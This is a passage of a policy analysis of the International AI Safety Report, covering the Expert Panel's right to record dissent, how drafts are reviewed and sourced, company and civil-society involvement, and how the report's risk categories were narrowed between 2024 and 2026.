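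The rules do not define consensus or set a deadline for objections. They also do not specify how long a note may be, who writes it, or whether the Chair may reply. The Chair did not reply to the notes printed in 2024. Those notes are in a clipped third person, like the minutes of a meeting, which suggests that the Secretariat wrote them up.

It is also unclear whether the right still exists. Under paragraph 15, these procedures apply only to the Interim Report and the 2025 Report. The UK government's web page about Bengio's Panel, last updated in July 2025, when preparations for the 2026 edition were well under way, still stated that the Report could note dissenting views. But the 2026 Report's account of its review process does not mention noting dissent. It says that the Chair and writers considered the reviewers' feedback and incorporated it "where appropriate". The Interim Report, by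 contrast, stated that members saw a near-final version and could have their differing views noted.

### Ireland's two notes

The only known use of the right is in the Interim Report, where a page near the end headed "Differing views" contains two entries, both from Seoighe.

In his first note, the complaint about tone, he accepted that the Interim Report described the future of AI as undetermined. But he worried that the language could leave readers thinking the outlook for humanity was bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers would then pay less attention.

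In the second note, Seoighe made two requests for future editions. He wanted them to assess how generative AI affects society in areas such as education, democratic processes and the information people rely on. This would include social as well as technical causes of risk, and the range of regulatory approaches that could reduce it alongside technical fixes. He also asked them to address human rights assessments, whose absence he called "a significant omission". In these assessments, someone examines how a system might affect people's fundamental rights before a developer builds or releases it.

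Neither note disputes a scientific finding. Seoighe objected to the impression the text gave and to what it left out. A Chair has the most freedom over these choices, and readers are least able to check them against the sources.

The complaint about tone is only partly fair. Bengio had limited the Interim Report to risks and ways of reducing them, and it said openly that it did not try to assess AI's benefits comprehensively, so it will disappoint anyone hoping for a balance of good and bad news. It also said that "nothing about the future of AI is inevitable", but Seoighe had anticipated that reply and argued that one reassuring sentence does not cancel the effect of many pages about harm. That is a reasonable worry about readers, and nothing in the Interim Report could refute it.

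His request to cover regulatory approaches did not strictly break the rule against policy recommendations, because a report can describe licensing, audits and liability without recommending any of them. But it would have drawn the writers into arguments about which laws work, and the Panel included people who had written or opposed those laws.

Before the Interim Report came out, Seoighe told the Irish newspaper Business Post, in *UK-led AI risk report will avoid ‘late scramble’ on safety*, that the report would be crucial to avoiding a late rush to regulate, and he promised "broad" guidance for policymakers on future rules. The text he then saw covered only technical measures, and his second note reads like the reaction of a supporter who had expected more.

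The notes seem to have had some effect. In January 2025 Seoighe told Silicon Republic that Ireland had raised objections about human rights in earlier drafts and that "the team in the UK" had dealt with them in later versions. He also described the Report's purpose differently, saying it was meant to examine what could go wrong. Bengio might have offered a similar defence against the complaint about tone.

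It is less clear how much Ireland gained. By 2025 Seoighe described the aim as making sure the text had "a reference" to the effect on individuals and their rights, which is less than a discussion of human rights assessments. The contents page of the 2025 Report lists no section on such assessments. It does list bias and privacy, which both affect people's rights, but the Interim Report had already covered them. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope and named human rights among the broader concerns that other assessments consider. By then Ireland had a different nominee, and the contents page lists no entry about the change.

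### Why no one else has objected in print

The contents pages of the 2025 and 2026 Reports list no section of differing views. A dissent recorded in a footnote would not appear there, but no member is known to have asked for one. The only dissent on public record therefore comes from one person, in the edition that had the least time for negotiation.

Perhaps the members agreed with the later texts. The 2025 Report acknowledges that they disagreed about AI, but a sceptic and a pessimist might both accept a description of their disagreement that sets out each side properly. Such agreement would be a credit to the writers.

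Seoighe's account suggests another possibility: members may have objected privately and the writers changed the draft. The procedure is supposed to work this way, and this is the only explanation with direct evidence behind it. It also fits the timing, since the Interim Report was rushed out in a few months, whereas the 2025 Report built on a published text and had more time for settling complaints. But one country's experience does not show that other members' comments also led to changes, and a member whose comments did not would have had little reason to tell the press.

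A third possible explanation is that Panel members don't care enough to object. The Report binds no government, recommends no specific policy and carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of the states that supported it. A busy official might decide that a questionable paragraph deep in the Report is not worth a dispute. The phrase "technical feedback only" lowers the stakes further, because members can later say they never endorsed anything.

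Some members may also have had objections that they did not want to publish. Seoighe's notes appear under his name with "Ireland" in brackets, so any reader would take them for an Irish position. Most officials would need permission to attach their country's name to such notes, and a foreign ministry might well prefer to raise objections privately with the Secretariat. Panel members from universities have more freedom, although they too owe their seats to a government. Seoighe, the only member who objected publicly, worked for a state agency, so official status does not rule out a public objection. But Ireland risked little by criticising a report run by a friendly neighbour.

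The American case is a reason not to read silence as consent. The United States commented on drafts of the 2026 Report, but none of its comments appeared as a printed objection. If it had stayed on the list, outsiders could not have told it apart from satisfied members. Some of the remaining 29 countries may also have had doubts but decided that leaving would cause more trouble than staying.

The Panel's silence is probably due mostly to private negotiation and low stakes, but outsiders can't confirm this because the comments are unpublished. The drafts seem to have been confidential too. AI Forum New Zealand, an industry and civil society group that reviewed the 2025 Report, said it set up a special subcommittee to respond because of the document's "confidential nature". Confidentiality is reasonable while the text is changing from week to week, and it lets officials admit doubts that their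 ministers would not want to read about. There is less reason for it once the Report is out, and the Secretariat, which already collects the Panel's comments in one place, could then publish them without names, with a line on how the writers responded to each.

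## How drafts are written, reviewed and sourced

The Panel is one of several groups that comment on drafts, and it does so late in the process. For the 2026 Report, outside specialists commented on early drafts before any Panel member was due to see the text. Companies and civil society groups then read the same version as the Panel. Bengio and colleagues explain this sequence near the front of that edition.

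### From early draft to finished chapter

The section on cyberattacks, which belongs to the 2026 Report's chapter on risks, would have gone through four stages.

1. Members of the writing team drafted it to a common plan. Besides the findings, every section covers what has changed since the last edition, what policymakers will find difficult, and where evidence is missing.
2. Outside specialists in the subject commented on the early draft.
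3. The team put the sections together and sent the consolidated draft to the Panel, the Senior Advisers, and representatives of companies and civil society groups.
4. The writers, chapter leads, lead writers and Bengio considered the comments and adopted those they thought appropriate.

The two rounds of review catch different mistakes. In the first round, a security researcher who reads only the cyberattack section can tell the writers that they have misunderstood a paper, which is easy to fix because nothing else depends on it yet. In the second, someone who reads the whole draft may notice that one risk gets far more space than another, or that two sections contradict each other, but the writers then have less time to reorganise the draft.

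The specialists in the first round are presumably the 71 people whom Bengio and colleagues thank as informal reviewers, including the labour economist David Autor and Jaime Sevilla of the research group Epoch AI. The list doesn't give employers, but it includes James Manyika, a senior executive at Google, and Allan Dafoe, who works at Google DeepMind. Some developers' staff therefore seem to have commented as individuals, and their companies also sent comments in the second round.

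The 2026 Report came out on 3 February, only about two months after its cutoff for evidence at the end of November 2025. Its examples of current systems include Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was released in mid-November. The second-round reviewers may have had a few weeks around Christmas to read a nearly complete text, but it seems more likely that they read an earlier version and the writers kept adding to it. If so, the newest claims had the fewest readers, even though they most needed checking.

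### How outside review grew

Bengio kept outside input to the Interim Report to a minimum. He wrote in a closing note that he had taken input from the writers, the Senior Advisers and experts needed for particular sections, including "a very limited set of civil society organisations". He left companies out to avoid conflicts of interest.

In the same note, Bengio announced a change, inviting companies and civil society groups to email evidence to the Secretariat. He wrote that companies had driven most of the recent advances in AI and had also produced research on risk that the Interim Report cited. The UK government's press release for the Interim Report, *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*, also promised that a range of contributors would inform the final version.

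By the time of the 2025 Report, companies were reviewing the draft. This gives them considerably more influence than submitting evidence, because a company can see and dispute what the writers plan to publish about its products.

| Thanked for comments or review | Interim Report | 2025 Report | First Key Update | 2026 Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 0 | 14 | 0 | 18 |
| Civil society groups | 4 | 19 | 0 | 30 |
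| Named individuals | 3 | 6 | 5 | 71 |

These counts treat Deloitte's American and British firms as one company. They leave out the UK AI Safety Institute, which commented on the Interim Report, and Concordia AI, which Bengio thanked separately in 2025.

Eleven of the 14 companies from 2025 returned in 2026. Lelapa AI of South Africa, the picture library Shutterstock and the Chinese developer Zhipu did not. Seven companies joined: OpenAI; LG AI Research and Naver, both of South Korea; Domyn of Italy; Digital Umuganda of Rwanda; Qhala of Kenya; and HumAIn.

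Nobody has explained why OpenAI was missing from the 2025 edition. It may have declined to take part. According to AI Forum New Zealand's *Shaping Global AI Safety*, 80 organisations were invited to contribute to that edition, but Bengio listed only 33 companies and civil society groups as reviewers.

Zhipu's departure left no Chinese company among the reviewers. Yet the 2026 Report gives 12 examples of language systems, and five came from the Chinese companies Zhipu, Tencent, Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Anthropic, Cohere, Google, LG and OpenAI, which developed five of the others, had a chance to correct the draft. The French company Mistral, which developed another, did not review it.

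Some groups on the civil society list have ties to industry or to the report's writers. The list includes NASSCOM, the trade association of India's software industry, and AI Forum New Zealand. Six of the eight people who prepared the forum's response in 2025 worked for companies, among them the telecoms firm Spark and the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald. Five of the 30 groups on the 2026 list employed someone on the writing team: the Carnegie Endowment, the Centre for the Governance of AI, SaferAI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Alan Turing Institute. Their comments may be excellent, but these groups are not quite outsiders. The longer list does, however, bring in groups from countries where none of the writers' employers are based, such as India, Kenya and Rwanda.

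### Should developers see the draft?

The best reason to include developers is that they know things about their systems that nobody else does. In the 2025 Report, Bengio described an "information gap" in which companies share little about their systems, especially before releasing them widely, and give both commercial and safety reasons for this. Drawing on a July 2024 meeting of experts, the Carnegie Endowment described a related dilemma. Relying only on peer-reviewed research would be more scientifically rigorous, but it would exclude the most current information, which the leading developers hold.

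This argument is weaker than it looks, because the Report reviews published evidence. If a reviewer from Anthropic tells the writers about an unpublished test, they cannot cite it. At most, they can soften or strengthen a claim because of evidence their readers will never see. A company's useful comments are therefore likely to be ordinary corrections, such as pointing out that the writers have misread a result or described a safeguard the company has since replaced. Reviewing the draft also doesn't oblige a company to reveal anything.

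The case against including developers is that they have money at stake. If the Report finds that safeguards are weak, regulators may impose expensive new ones. A company can tilt the text in its favour even if all its comments are correct, by challenging every unflattering sentence and leaving the flattering mistakes alone. The problem is worse because the writers often have no independent way to check what a developer tells them about its own model.

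Keeping companies out would not remove their influence, however, because the writers rely heavily on research that companies publish. It seems fair to let a company check summaries of its work, as long as it has no say over the final wording. The Report's arrangement is close to the industry council that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed for the UN's panel, but that council would represent small firms and businesses that use AI as well as the large developers, and a second council would represent civil society. Permanent councils would at least have a known role and membership, whereas the Secretariat has not published how it chooses whom to invite.

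### What counts as a good source

Much AI research appears online as preprints, papers that their authors post before a journal or conference has had independent experts check them. Some never go through that check, which is called peer review. The UK government's rules of February 2024 therefore allow sources that are not peer-reviewed, as long as they are "high-quality" and the writers acknowledge their limitations. In the Interim Report, Bengio gave six criteria for a high-quality source:

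- It makes an original contribution that advances the field.
- It engages thoroughly with earlier research and interprets it accurately.
- It discusses possible objections in good faith.
- It describes its methods clearly and examines the choice of them critically.
- It is open about the limitations of those methods.
- It has been influential among scientists.

Bengio did not say whether a source must meet all six. The last is hard to apply in a fast-moving field, because a paper published two weeks before the writers finish cannot have influenced many people. The criteria also fit company documents badly. When developers release a model, they often publish a system card, which describes how they tested the model and what safeguards it has. System cards rarely include arguments against their own conclusions, but they may be the only detailed source on a new model, and the 2026 Report cites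 several.

Bengio kept all six criteria in the 2025 Report but called them "indicators". The introduction to the 2026 Report omits both the list and the earlier warning that some sources are not peer-reviewed. Instead, Bengio and colleagues compare the evidence for different risks. They describe the evidence on harms from AI-generated media and on cybersecurity vulnerabilities as robust, while the evidence on risks from future systems comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

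That comparison is more useful to a minister than a general definition of good research, but anyone who wants to challenge a particular citation no longer has a published standard for judging it.

### The asterisk on company research

The writers put an asterisk next to the reference number of AI company research, so readers can spot it without checking the reference list. In the Interim Report, a source got an asterisk if an AI company had published it, or if it was a preprint and at least half of its authors worked for an AI company. The First Key Update and the 2026 Report also use the asterisk.

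The 2026 definition covers papers published by a for-profit AI company and papers with more than half their authors working for one. A paper with exactly half its authors at such a company no longer qualifies. The definition also no longer contains the word "preprint", so it should now include company research published in journals and at conferences.

In practice, papers from AI companies often have no asterisk. Two well-known papers on training AI with human feedback appear next to each other in the 2026 reference list, one mostly from OpenAI and the other from Anthropic. The Anthropic paper, cited as a preprint, has an asterisk, but the OpenAI paper, cited from a conference, doesn't. Neither does a Google paper on medical diagnosis published in *Nature*.

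The oddest case is *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words*, a Google paper on image recognition. Bengio cited the conference version without an asterisk in the Interim Report. In 2026, he and his colleagues cited the preprint with an asterisk, although the authors and their employer were the same.

The writers seem to have changed the definition but kept applying the old one. They should follow the new one, which is better because a company still has an interest in the results of its paper after peer review. The old rule has some logic, since independent experts have checked the methods of a peer-reviewed paper.

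Of the first 100 references in the 2026 Report, 45 have asterisks. This overstates how much the argument relies on company research, because 31 of the 45 belong to a table of AI products, for which the manufacturer is the natural source. Of the 61 references outside the table, 14 have asterisks, which is probably an undercount because some asterisks are missing. Bengio and colleagues also do not explain how much a reader should discount a marked source.

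The Report has no symbol to show when its writers cite their own work. Charlotte Stix and Girish Sastry co-wrote a paper on the AI systems that companies use internally, Rishi Bommasani and Sayash Kapoor co-wrote one on how transparent developers are about their models, and Stephen Casper co-wrote one on reporting AI test results. All five were on the 2026 writing team, and the 2026 Report cites all three papers. Banning self-citation would exclude good research in such a small field, but adding a second symbol to mark it would take almost no effort.

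### Keeping up with the field

The writers stopped adding evidence to the 2025 Report on 5 December 2024, eight weeks before publication, so that they could finish the text. The cutoff for the 2026 Report was the end of November 2025, about nine weeks before publication, though the writers included at least one later source, DeepSeek's December paper on its V3.2 model.

In the eight weeks after the 2025 deadline, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, that were much better than any before. Bengio left the chapters as they were and added a note under his own name, in which he told readers to bear in mind that AI had improved since the writers finished. Footnotes in the summary refer readers to the note. This was quick and candid, but the note gives one person's interpretation, and there is no sign that the Panel or the outside reviewers had a chance to comment on it. The contents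 page of the 2026 Report lists no similar note.

The Key Updates of October and November 2025 were a more ambitious answer. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl promised policymakers timely evidence that would still meet the Report's high standards. The first update covered new capabilities and what they meant for several risks, and the second covered safeguards and risk management. In AAP's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, Bengio described the first as a bridge to the 2026 Report.

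The First Key Update had less outside review than a full edition. The Panel, 23 Senior Advisers and a writing team of 18 were involved, but Bengio thanked only five outside experts for comments, and no companies or civil society groups. Less review is reasonable for a short document that has to come out quickly, but it means the promise about standards is slightly overstated.

The timing was less helpful. The first Key Update came more than eight months after the 2025 Report, the second came within six weeks of the first, and the 2026 Report followed ten weeks later. No Key Update appears to have come out since. A minister who consults the series in December 2026 will find almost no evidence less than a year old.

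### What outsiders cannot check

Under the 2024 rules, the process should be "open and publicly known", except where governments need confidentiality. The UK government said that the 2025 Report followed those rules. But the rules don't require anyone to publish reviewers' comments or the writers' replies, both of which the IPCC publishes. Comments from the Panel, companies and civil society groups appear to be unpublished for every edition.

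AI Forum New Zealand voluntarily published a summary of its comments on the 2025 Report. It had told the writers that AI's risks often fall disproportionately on Māori and other indigenous peoples, partly because of biased algorithms and limited data. It also asked for more attention to languages with few digital resources, privacy, intellectual property, and the combination of AI and robotics.

The 2025 Report covers bias, privacy and copyright, but the Interim Report did too, so a reader cannot tell whether the forum changed anything. If the writers rejected one of the forum's points, the reader cannot find out why. No major developer seems to have published even this much about its own comments.

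Suppose a draft stated that users could easily get around a company's safeguards, and the company persuaded the writers to add "in some cases". The change would make the sentence more accurate if the company had good evidence, but needlessly weaker if it had only been persistent. An outsider could not tell which had happened, because the published report shows the sources and asterisks but not the original sentence or who objected to it. The list of reviewers names companies such as Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the employees who wrote their comments, who might have been safety researchers or lobbyists.

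Companies might be more guarded if they knew their comments would be published, and the writers could lose some useful corrections. The Secretariat could reduce that problem by removing trade secrets from the comments. The companies' comments are still the most worth publishing, because the companies have the same conflict of interest as in 2024.

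## How the risk categories were chosen and then narrowed

Every edition of the Report, beginning with the Interim Report in May 2024, has sorted the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The Interim and 2025 Reports each covered 13 risks, while the 2026 Report covers eight.

### What separates the categories

The categories sort harms by cause. Malicious use covers harms that someone deliberately used AI to cause. Malfunctions cover harms that nobody intended, which happen when an AI system fails or behaves unexpectedly. Systemic risks come from the adoption of AI across society and the economy, so they cannot be traced to one bad actor or faulty product.

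Many cases are easy to categorize. If a criminal clones an executive's voice and persuades an employee to transfer money, that is malicious use, because the cloning software worked properly and the harm came from the criminal's intentions.

Privacy is harder to place in a single category. In the 2025 Report, Bengio described systems that accidentally reveal personal details from their training data, which sounds like a malfunction. He also described people using AI to infer sensitive facts about someone, which sounds like malicious use. Yet he listed privacy as a systemic risk, perhaps because hospitals and employers were adopting AI in sensitive settings, which gives both problems more chances to occur. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the categories are "not exhaustive or mutually exclusive".

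Sorting risks by cause is useful because the remedies differ. A company can close a fraudster's account or retrain a model that leaks data, but neither step helps a translator whose clients have all switched to AI.

No edition ranks the risks from most to least serious, though. Bengio's definition of a risk in the Interim Report would allow a ranking, since it combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues also warned that including a risk does not necessarily mean that it is likely or severe, or that governments should act on it.

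### From Bletchley to the Interim Report

The organisers of the Bletchley summit planned to focus on two kinds of risk. *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a briefing document for the event, lists them as misuse, such as help with biological or cyber attacks, and loss of control over advanced systems.

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), the governments at the summit kept the focus on deliberate misuse and problems of control as dangers at the frontier of AI. They were especially worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. A separate paragraph covers issues that AI raises more generally, including fairness, bias, privacy and human rights. The governments called these "critically important" too, but did not tie them to the most capable models.

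Neither document has a category for systemic risks. The closest precedent for one is in the UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the summit that groups risks under societal harms, misuse and loss of control. The paper also describes "cross-cutting risk factors", conditions that make several risks worse, and the Interim Report has a section with the same name.

The Interim Report very probably used this paper as a starting point. Bengio, Narayanan, Christiano and the safety engineer John McDermid had all commented on the paper before they worked on the Interim Report, and the two introductions open with the same sentence.

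Loss of control had been a separate category, but the Interim Report made it one of three malfunctions, alongside unreliable products and bias. The UK government had treated bias as a societal harm and market concentration as a cross-cutting factor. The Interim Report made market concentration a systemic risk.

Bias could reasonably go in either category. A recruitment tool that gives women lower scores is a faulty product, but if most large employers buy it, the damage spreads through the whole labour market. The choice mattered later because most of the 2026 cuts were in one category.

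There is no public record of what happened between the Panel's early advice on scope and Bengio's final decision. The published accounts of the process mention no vote, ranking or formal survey of experts to choose the risks, and they do not list the risks Bengio rejected. As far as outsiders can tell, he chose the risks using his editorial judgement after consultation. For example, Bengio was not obliged to agree when Seoighe asked for more on rights and society.

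Bengio had already made a larger cut by limiting the Interim Report to general-purpose AI. This excluded "narrow" AI, which does one job or a few similar ones, so it left out many biased hiring tools and self-driving car crashes. It also excluded lethal autonomous weapons, which Bengio left to other forums. The original 13 risks were therefore never a full list of AI risks. In 2024 Bengio explained the limit partly by the short time available for writing. There was more time to write the 2025 Report, but it kept the same limit, and Bengio now justified the limit only by the speed of progress in general-purpose AI and the shortage of research on its risks.

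### What a Delphi study would have added

A Delphi study would have left a clearer record of how the risk categories were chosen. In this kind of survey, experts answer a questionnaire separately, see the group's anonymous answers, and then answer again, often over two or three rounds.

If Bengio had asked 60 experts to anonymously score the severity of each candidate risk from 1 to 9, readers could have seen which risks narrowly missed the list and whether the economists and computer scientists scored them differently. Anonymity would also have made it easier for a junior researcher to disagree with Hinton or Bengio.

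The main drawback of a Delphi study is that each round can take weeks, and the Interim Report's rushed schedule left little time for that. A Delphi study would have been more practical for the 2026 Report, which had a year of preparation.

Even with more time, the scores would have depended on who received the questionnaire, and someone would have had to choose those people. Delphi studies also tend to reward agreement. If half of the experts gave loss of control a 2 and the other half gave it a 9, a rule that required consensus would drop it, but ministers especially need someone to explain the risks that experts disagree about. I think a published survey would have been useful as advice, but a poor way to make the final choice.

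For the 2026 Report, Bengio and his colleagues used expert forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, including a median prediction that AI will use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030. They could have surveyed experts in a similar way about which risks to include.

### The risks in each edition

The names of the risks have changed slightly over time, so this table uses common ones.

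| Risk | Category | Interim Report | 2025 Report | 2026 Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake content that harms individuals | Malicious use | Yes | Yes | Yes, with other criminal uses |
| Manipulation of opinion | Malicious use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Malicious use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Malicious use | Biological only | Yes | Yes |
| Unreliable products | Malfunction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
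| Bias | Malfunction | Yes | Yes | No |
| Loss of control | Malfunction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Labour market effects | Systemic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Global divide in AI research | Systemic | Yes | Yes | No |
| Market concentration and single points of failure | Systemic | Yes | Yes | No |
| Environmental damage | Systemic | Yes | Yes | No |
| Privacy | Systemic | Yes | Yes | No |
| Copyright | Systemic | Yes | Yes | No |
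| Threats to human autonomy | Systemic | No | No | Yes |
| **Total** | | **13** | **13** | **8** |

"No" means that a risk has no section of its own, although it may come up elsewhere.

The first two lists are nearly identical. The main addition in 2025 was chemical weapons. Bengio had left chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons out of the Interim Report because there was too little scientific work to draw on.

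The Interim Report's chapter on risks ended with cross-cutting factors, such as the difficulty of understanding how models work and the pressure on companies to release products quickly. Later editions cover similar material in the chapter on risk management.

The 2025 Report's chapter on risks ended with a section on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The 2026 Report also moved this subject to its chapter on risk management. It fits better there, because releasing a model's weights can increase or reduce other risks but isn't a separate kind of harm.

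The 2026 cuts removed five of the six systemic risks, leaving only labour market effects. They also removed one of the three malfunction risks, but none of the four malicious use risks.

The page counts show the same shift. These are approximate and come from the contents pages:

| Pages on | Interim Report | 2025 Report | 2026 Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 6 | 26 | 26 |
| Malfunctions | 7 | 22 | 13 |
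| Systemic risks | 9 | 39 | 12 |

Because the layout changed, page shares are a better guide than page totals. Malicious use rose from 30% of the pages on risks in 2025 to 51% in 2026, while systemic risks fell from 45% to 24%. The 2026 Report has no section on the environment, which was the longest section on any risk in 2025 at 11 pages, one more than loss of control.

The new section covers human autonomy, which is people's ability to make informed choices and act on them. Bengio and colleagues report early evidence that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking and make people trust its answers without checking them. They also report that "companion" apps have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show signs of increased loneliness and less contact with other people.

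### Why the list shrank

The 2026 Report covers only emerging risks, which it defines as those that arise "at the frontier of AI capabilities". Bengio wrote in his foreword that he and his colleagues had narrowed the scope after "extensive consultation". He argued that rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report would complement other efforts, including the UN's scientific panel on AI.

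Readers cannot assess the consultation because Bengio did not say who took part, what choices he offered them or how many objected. The Panel would be an obvious group to consult, but its stated role by then was "technical feedback only", which does not seem to cover a decision to drop discrimination as a risk category.

The argument from uncertainty is better. A minister who wants to know about copyright can ask a government lawyer, but few officials can judge whether a new model could help an amateur make a pathogen. If the writers' time is limited, they should arguably spend it on the subjects where ministers have the fewest other sources of advice.

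However, uncertainty does not explain the list very well, because Bengio and colleagues kept AI-generated media even though they describe the evidence on its harms as robust. It is also not obviously a frontier risk, because many of the tools people use to make fake sexual images are cheap and require no technical skill. Companion apps also do not seem to need the most capable models.

Market concentration, on the other hand, would pass both tests. According to the 2026 Report, developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which keeps most competitors out. Nobody knows how much damage would follow if hospitals and banks all relied on the same few models and one of them failed. India's technology minister, Vaishnaw, wrote in his foreword that the 2026 Report reviews "concentration of power", but the contents page lists no section on it.

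The aim of complementing others' work probably explains more of the cuts than the other two reasons do. When the UK government announced the Report in November 2023, it already promised a "narrowly defined scope" that would complement work by the UN and the OECD. The narrowing could therefore be seen as a return to the original plan.

But "narrow" in 2023 referred to the AI systems that the Report would study, and did not clearly limit the kinds of harm. The UK government's rules of February 2024 make this distinction fairly plain, since they call for reports that are "comprehensive of capabilities and risks" for whichever systems are in scope. A chatbot that discriminates against disabled people is still a general-purpose system, so on a natural reading of the rules, the Report should cover it. A later version of the rules might have relaxed this aim, but none seems to be public.

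The UN's panel published nothing until July 2026, five months after the 2026 Report. During those five months, anyone who wanted this series' view of bias or the environment had to rely on evidence from before December 2024.

A simpler motive for narrowing the categories may also have been to shorten the report. The conclusion starts on page 214 of the 2025 Report and page 146 of the 2026 Report. Busy officials are more likely to read a shorter report, and the writers can check fewer subjects more carefully. This would have been a legitimate reason, though Bengio did not give it.

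### Did documented harms lose out?

The main objection to the narrowing is that it favours possible disasters over harms that people already suffer. More than 100 trade unions, charities and other groups made this complaint before the Report existed, in an October 2023 letter to Sunak about the coming summit. They argued that AI was already hurting people, for instance when an algorithm fired them or unfairly profiled them for a loan, and that the summit was neglecting those people.

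Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson had made a related argument in *Science* that July. They wanted AI safety research to take account of the societies that use the technology, and they thought no group of experts, least of all technologists alone, should decide which risks count. Nelson has been a Senior Adviser for every edition of the Report. Both complaints came before the 2026 cuts, but they apply more strongly to those cuts than to the Interim Report, which covered bias, privacy and inequality between countries.

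Readers can test the objection against the 2025 Report, because Bengio divided the risks by the state of the evidence. He described some harms as already well established: scams, sexual images made without consent, child sexual abuse material, biased outputs, unreliable answers and privacy violations. He wrote that evidence was only gradually emerging for others, such as large-scale effects on jobs, AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control.

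The objection is partly right. A year later, two of the established harms, bias and privacy, no longer had their own sections, while every emerging risk he had named still did.

The 2026 Report is not mostly about speculative dangers. Its first section on risks covers fraud, blackmail and sexual abuse, with figures on how many people have encountered them. For example, in a survey across ten countries, 2.2% of respondents said that someone had made fake intimate images of them. Loss of control gained a larger share of the pages, but it still takes up only eight of about 51. Privacy is also a less clear case than it looks, because Bengio noted in 2025 that researchers had found no evidence of widespread violations linked to general-purpose AI.

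The omission of bias is the hardest to defend. The harm was well documented, and the 2025 Report said that new evidence had revealed subtler forms of bias and that attempts to correct it can reduce accuracy or privacy. A minister deciding whether to let a welfare office use a chatbot would want to know whether any of this had improved.

The 2026 Report still mentions some of the dropped subjects, but often as facts about AI's abilities or growth rather than as risks. It notes that current systems perform worse in languages that are less common in their training data, which earlier editions discussed under bias as one cause of unequal treatment. It also estimates that the largest training runs in 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts of power. The 2025 Report had a section on the environmental effects of such growth, but the 2026 Report considers whether a shortage of electricity will slow AI down,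 and concludes that it probably won't before the end of the decade.

Officials who use the Report as one source among several can look up bias elsewhere. The omissions matter more if they take it for a complete list of AI's dangers, because they may then assume that a missing risk has become less serious. The 2026 Report has a footnote near the front warning that its scope is narrower than before. The footnote names bias, the environment, privacy and copyright, but leaves out market concentration and the research divide. Many ministers will read only the executive summary, which explains the focus on emerging risks but doesn't list anything that the writers dropped.

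A single page on the missing subjects, with references to the best recent assessments of each, would have prevented most of the confusion. Writing it would also have forced the writers to check whether anyone else was covering those subjects.

### The EU's shorter list

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has a list of risks with more direct consequences for companies. The Code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess four systemic risks in their most capable models:

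- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale

They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health and fundamental rights, but the Code gives them more freedom to decide which of these apply.

The Report covers all four of the Code's subjects, except for radiological and nuclear weapons, but it doesn't classify any of them as systemic. It puts loss of control under malfunctions and the other three under malicious use. The two systemic risks in the 2026 Report, labour market effects and threats to human autonomy, are not among the Code's four.

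The AI Act and the Report use "systemic risk" differently. In the AI Act, a systemic risk is one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, with effects large enough to matter across the EU. In the Report, it is a risk that comes from the use of AI throughout society. If one model helped a terrorist grow a dangerous virus, EU law would treat that as a systemic risk, while the Report would call it malicious use. If thousands of firms replaced their clerks with several companies' products, the Report would call the job losses systemic, but a regulator would struggle to blame them on any one model. The Report notes the difference in a footnote.

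The Code's list is shorter partly because companies have to act on it. Before releasing a model, a developer can test whether it finds software vulnerabilities, but cannot run a similar test for unemployment, which depends on what employers and governments do after the release.

Several people worked on both documents. Bengio chaired the Code's working group on technical ways of reducing risk, with Privitera as a vice-chair. Marietje Schaake, a Senior Adviser to the Report, chaired the group on governance. Nuria Oliver, Spain's member of the Panel, co-chaired the group on transparency and copyright, where Rishi Bommasani was a vice-chair. However, Matthias Samwald of the Medical University of Vienna, who is not on the Report's contributor lists, chaired the group responsible for identifying and assessing risks, so the overlap does not mean that Bengio wrote both risk lists.

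It is unclear how much the Code's drafters relied on the Report. The two lists may be alike because both draw on the Bletchley Declaration. The preamble to the AI Act lists risks identified by "international approaches", beginning with misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The second phrase comes straight from the Declaration. The European Parliament approved the Act in March 2024, two months before the Interim Report came out, so lawmakers could not have taken the phrase from the Report.

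The same preamble also mentions harmful bias, discrimination and threats to privacy, so the first draft of the Code, in November 2024, included large-scale discrimination among its systemic risks. By the third draft, in March 2025, companies no longer had to assess it by default. Some politicians who had negotiated the AI Act, including Brando Benifei, protested that the drafters were making the protection of fundamental rights and democracy optional.

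The European Commission published each draft, so critics could see that discrimination had been removed from the fixed list of risks and object four months before the final version. They did not get it restored. Readers of the International AI Safety Report, however, learned that bias had been dropped only when the 2026 Report came out.

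## How the text reports what experts disagree about

Researchers often disagree about the risks that have their own sections in the report. Under Principle 8 of the UK government's rules, the writers should "clearly state where expert consensus exists". When researchers in the field disagree, the writers should explain what they disagree about and why, and describe the debate objectively.

Explaining "why" experts disagree is the hardest part of following principle 8, because it requires finding a premise that one side accepts and the other rejects. The principle does not define consensus or say who belongs to the expert community, so the Chair has to judge both. Unlike the Panel's right to a printed objection, the principle has no expiry date, so it presumably still applies.

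### Why the writers give no single verdict

The Interim Report often "does not put forward confident views", although its writers could have weighed the evidence and given one answer for each risk, such as a 5% chance that AI escapes human control by 2040. Bengio explained there that research on general-purpose AI was "not yet settled science" and that a consensus on its risks was "still being forged". He gave almost the same explanation in 2025, but by then he called the science unsettled only "in many cases".

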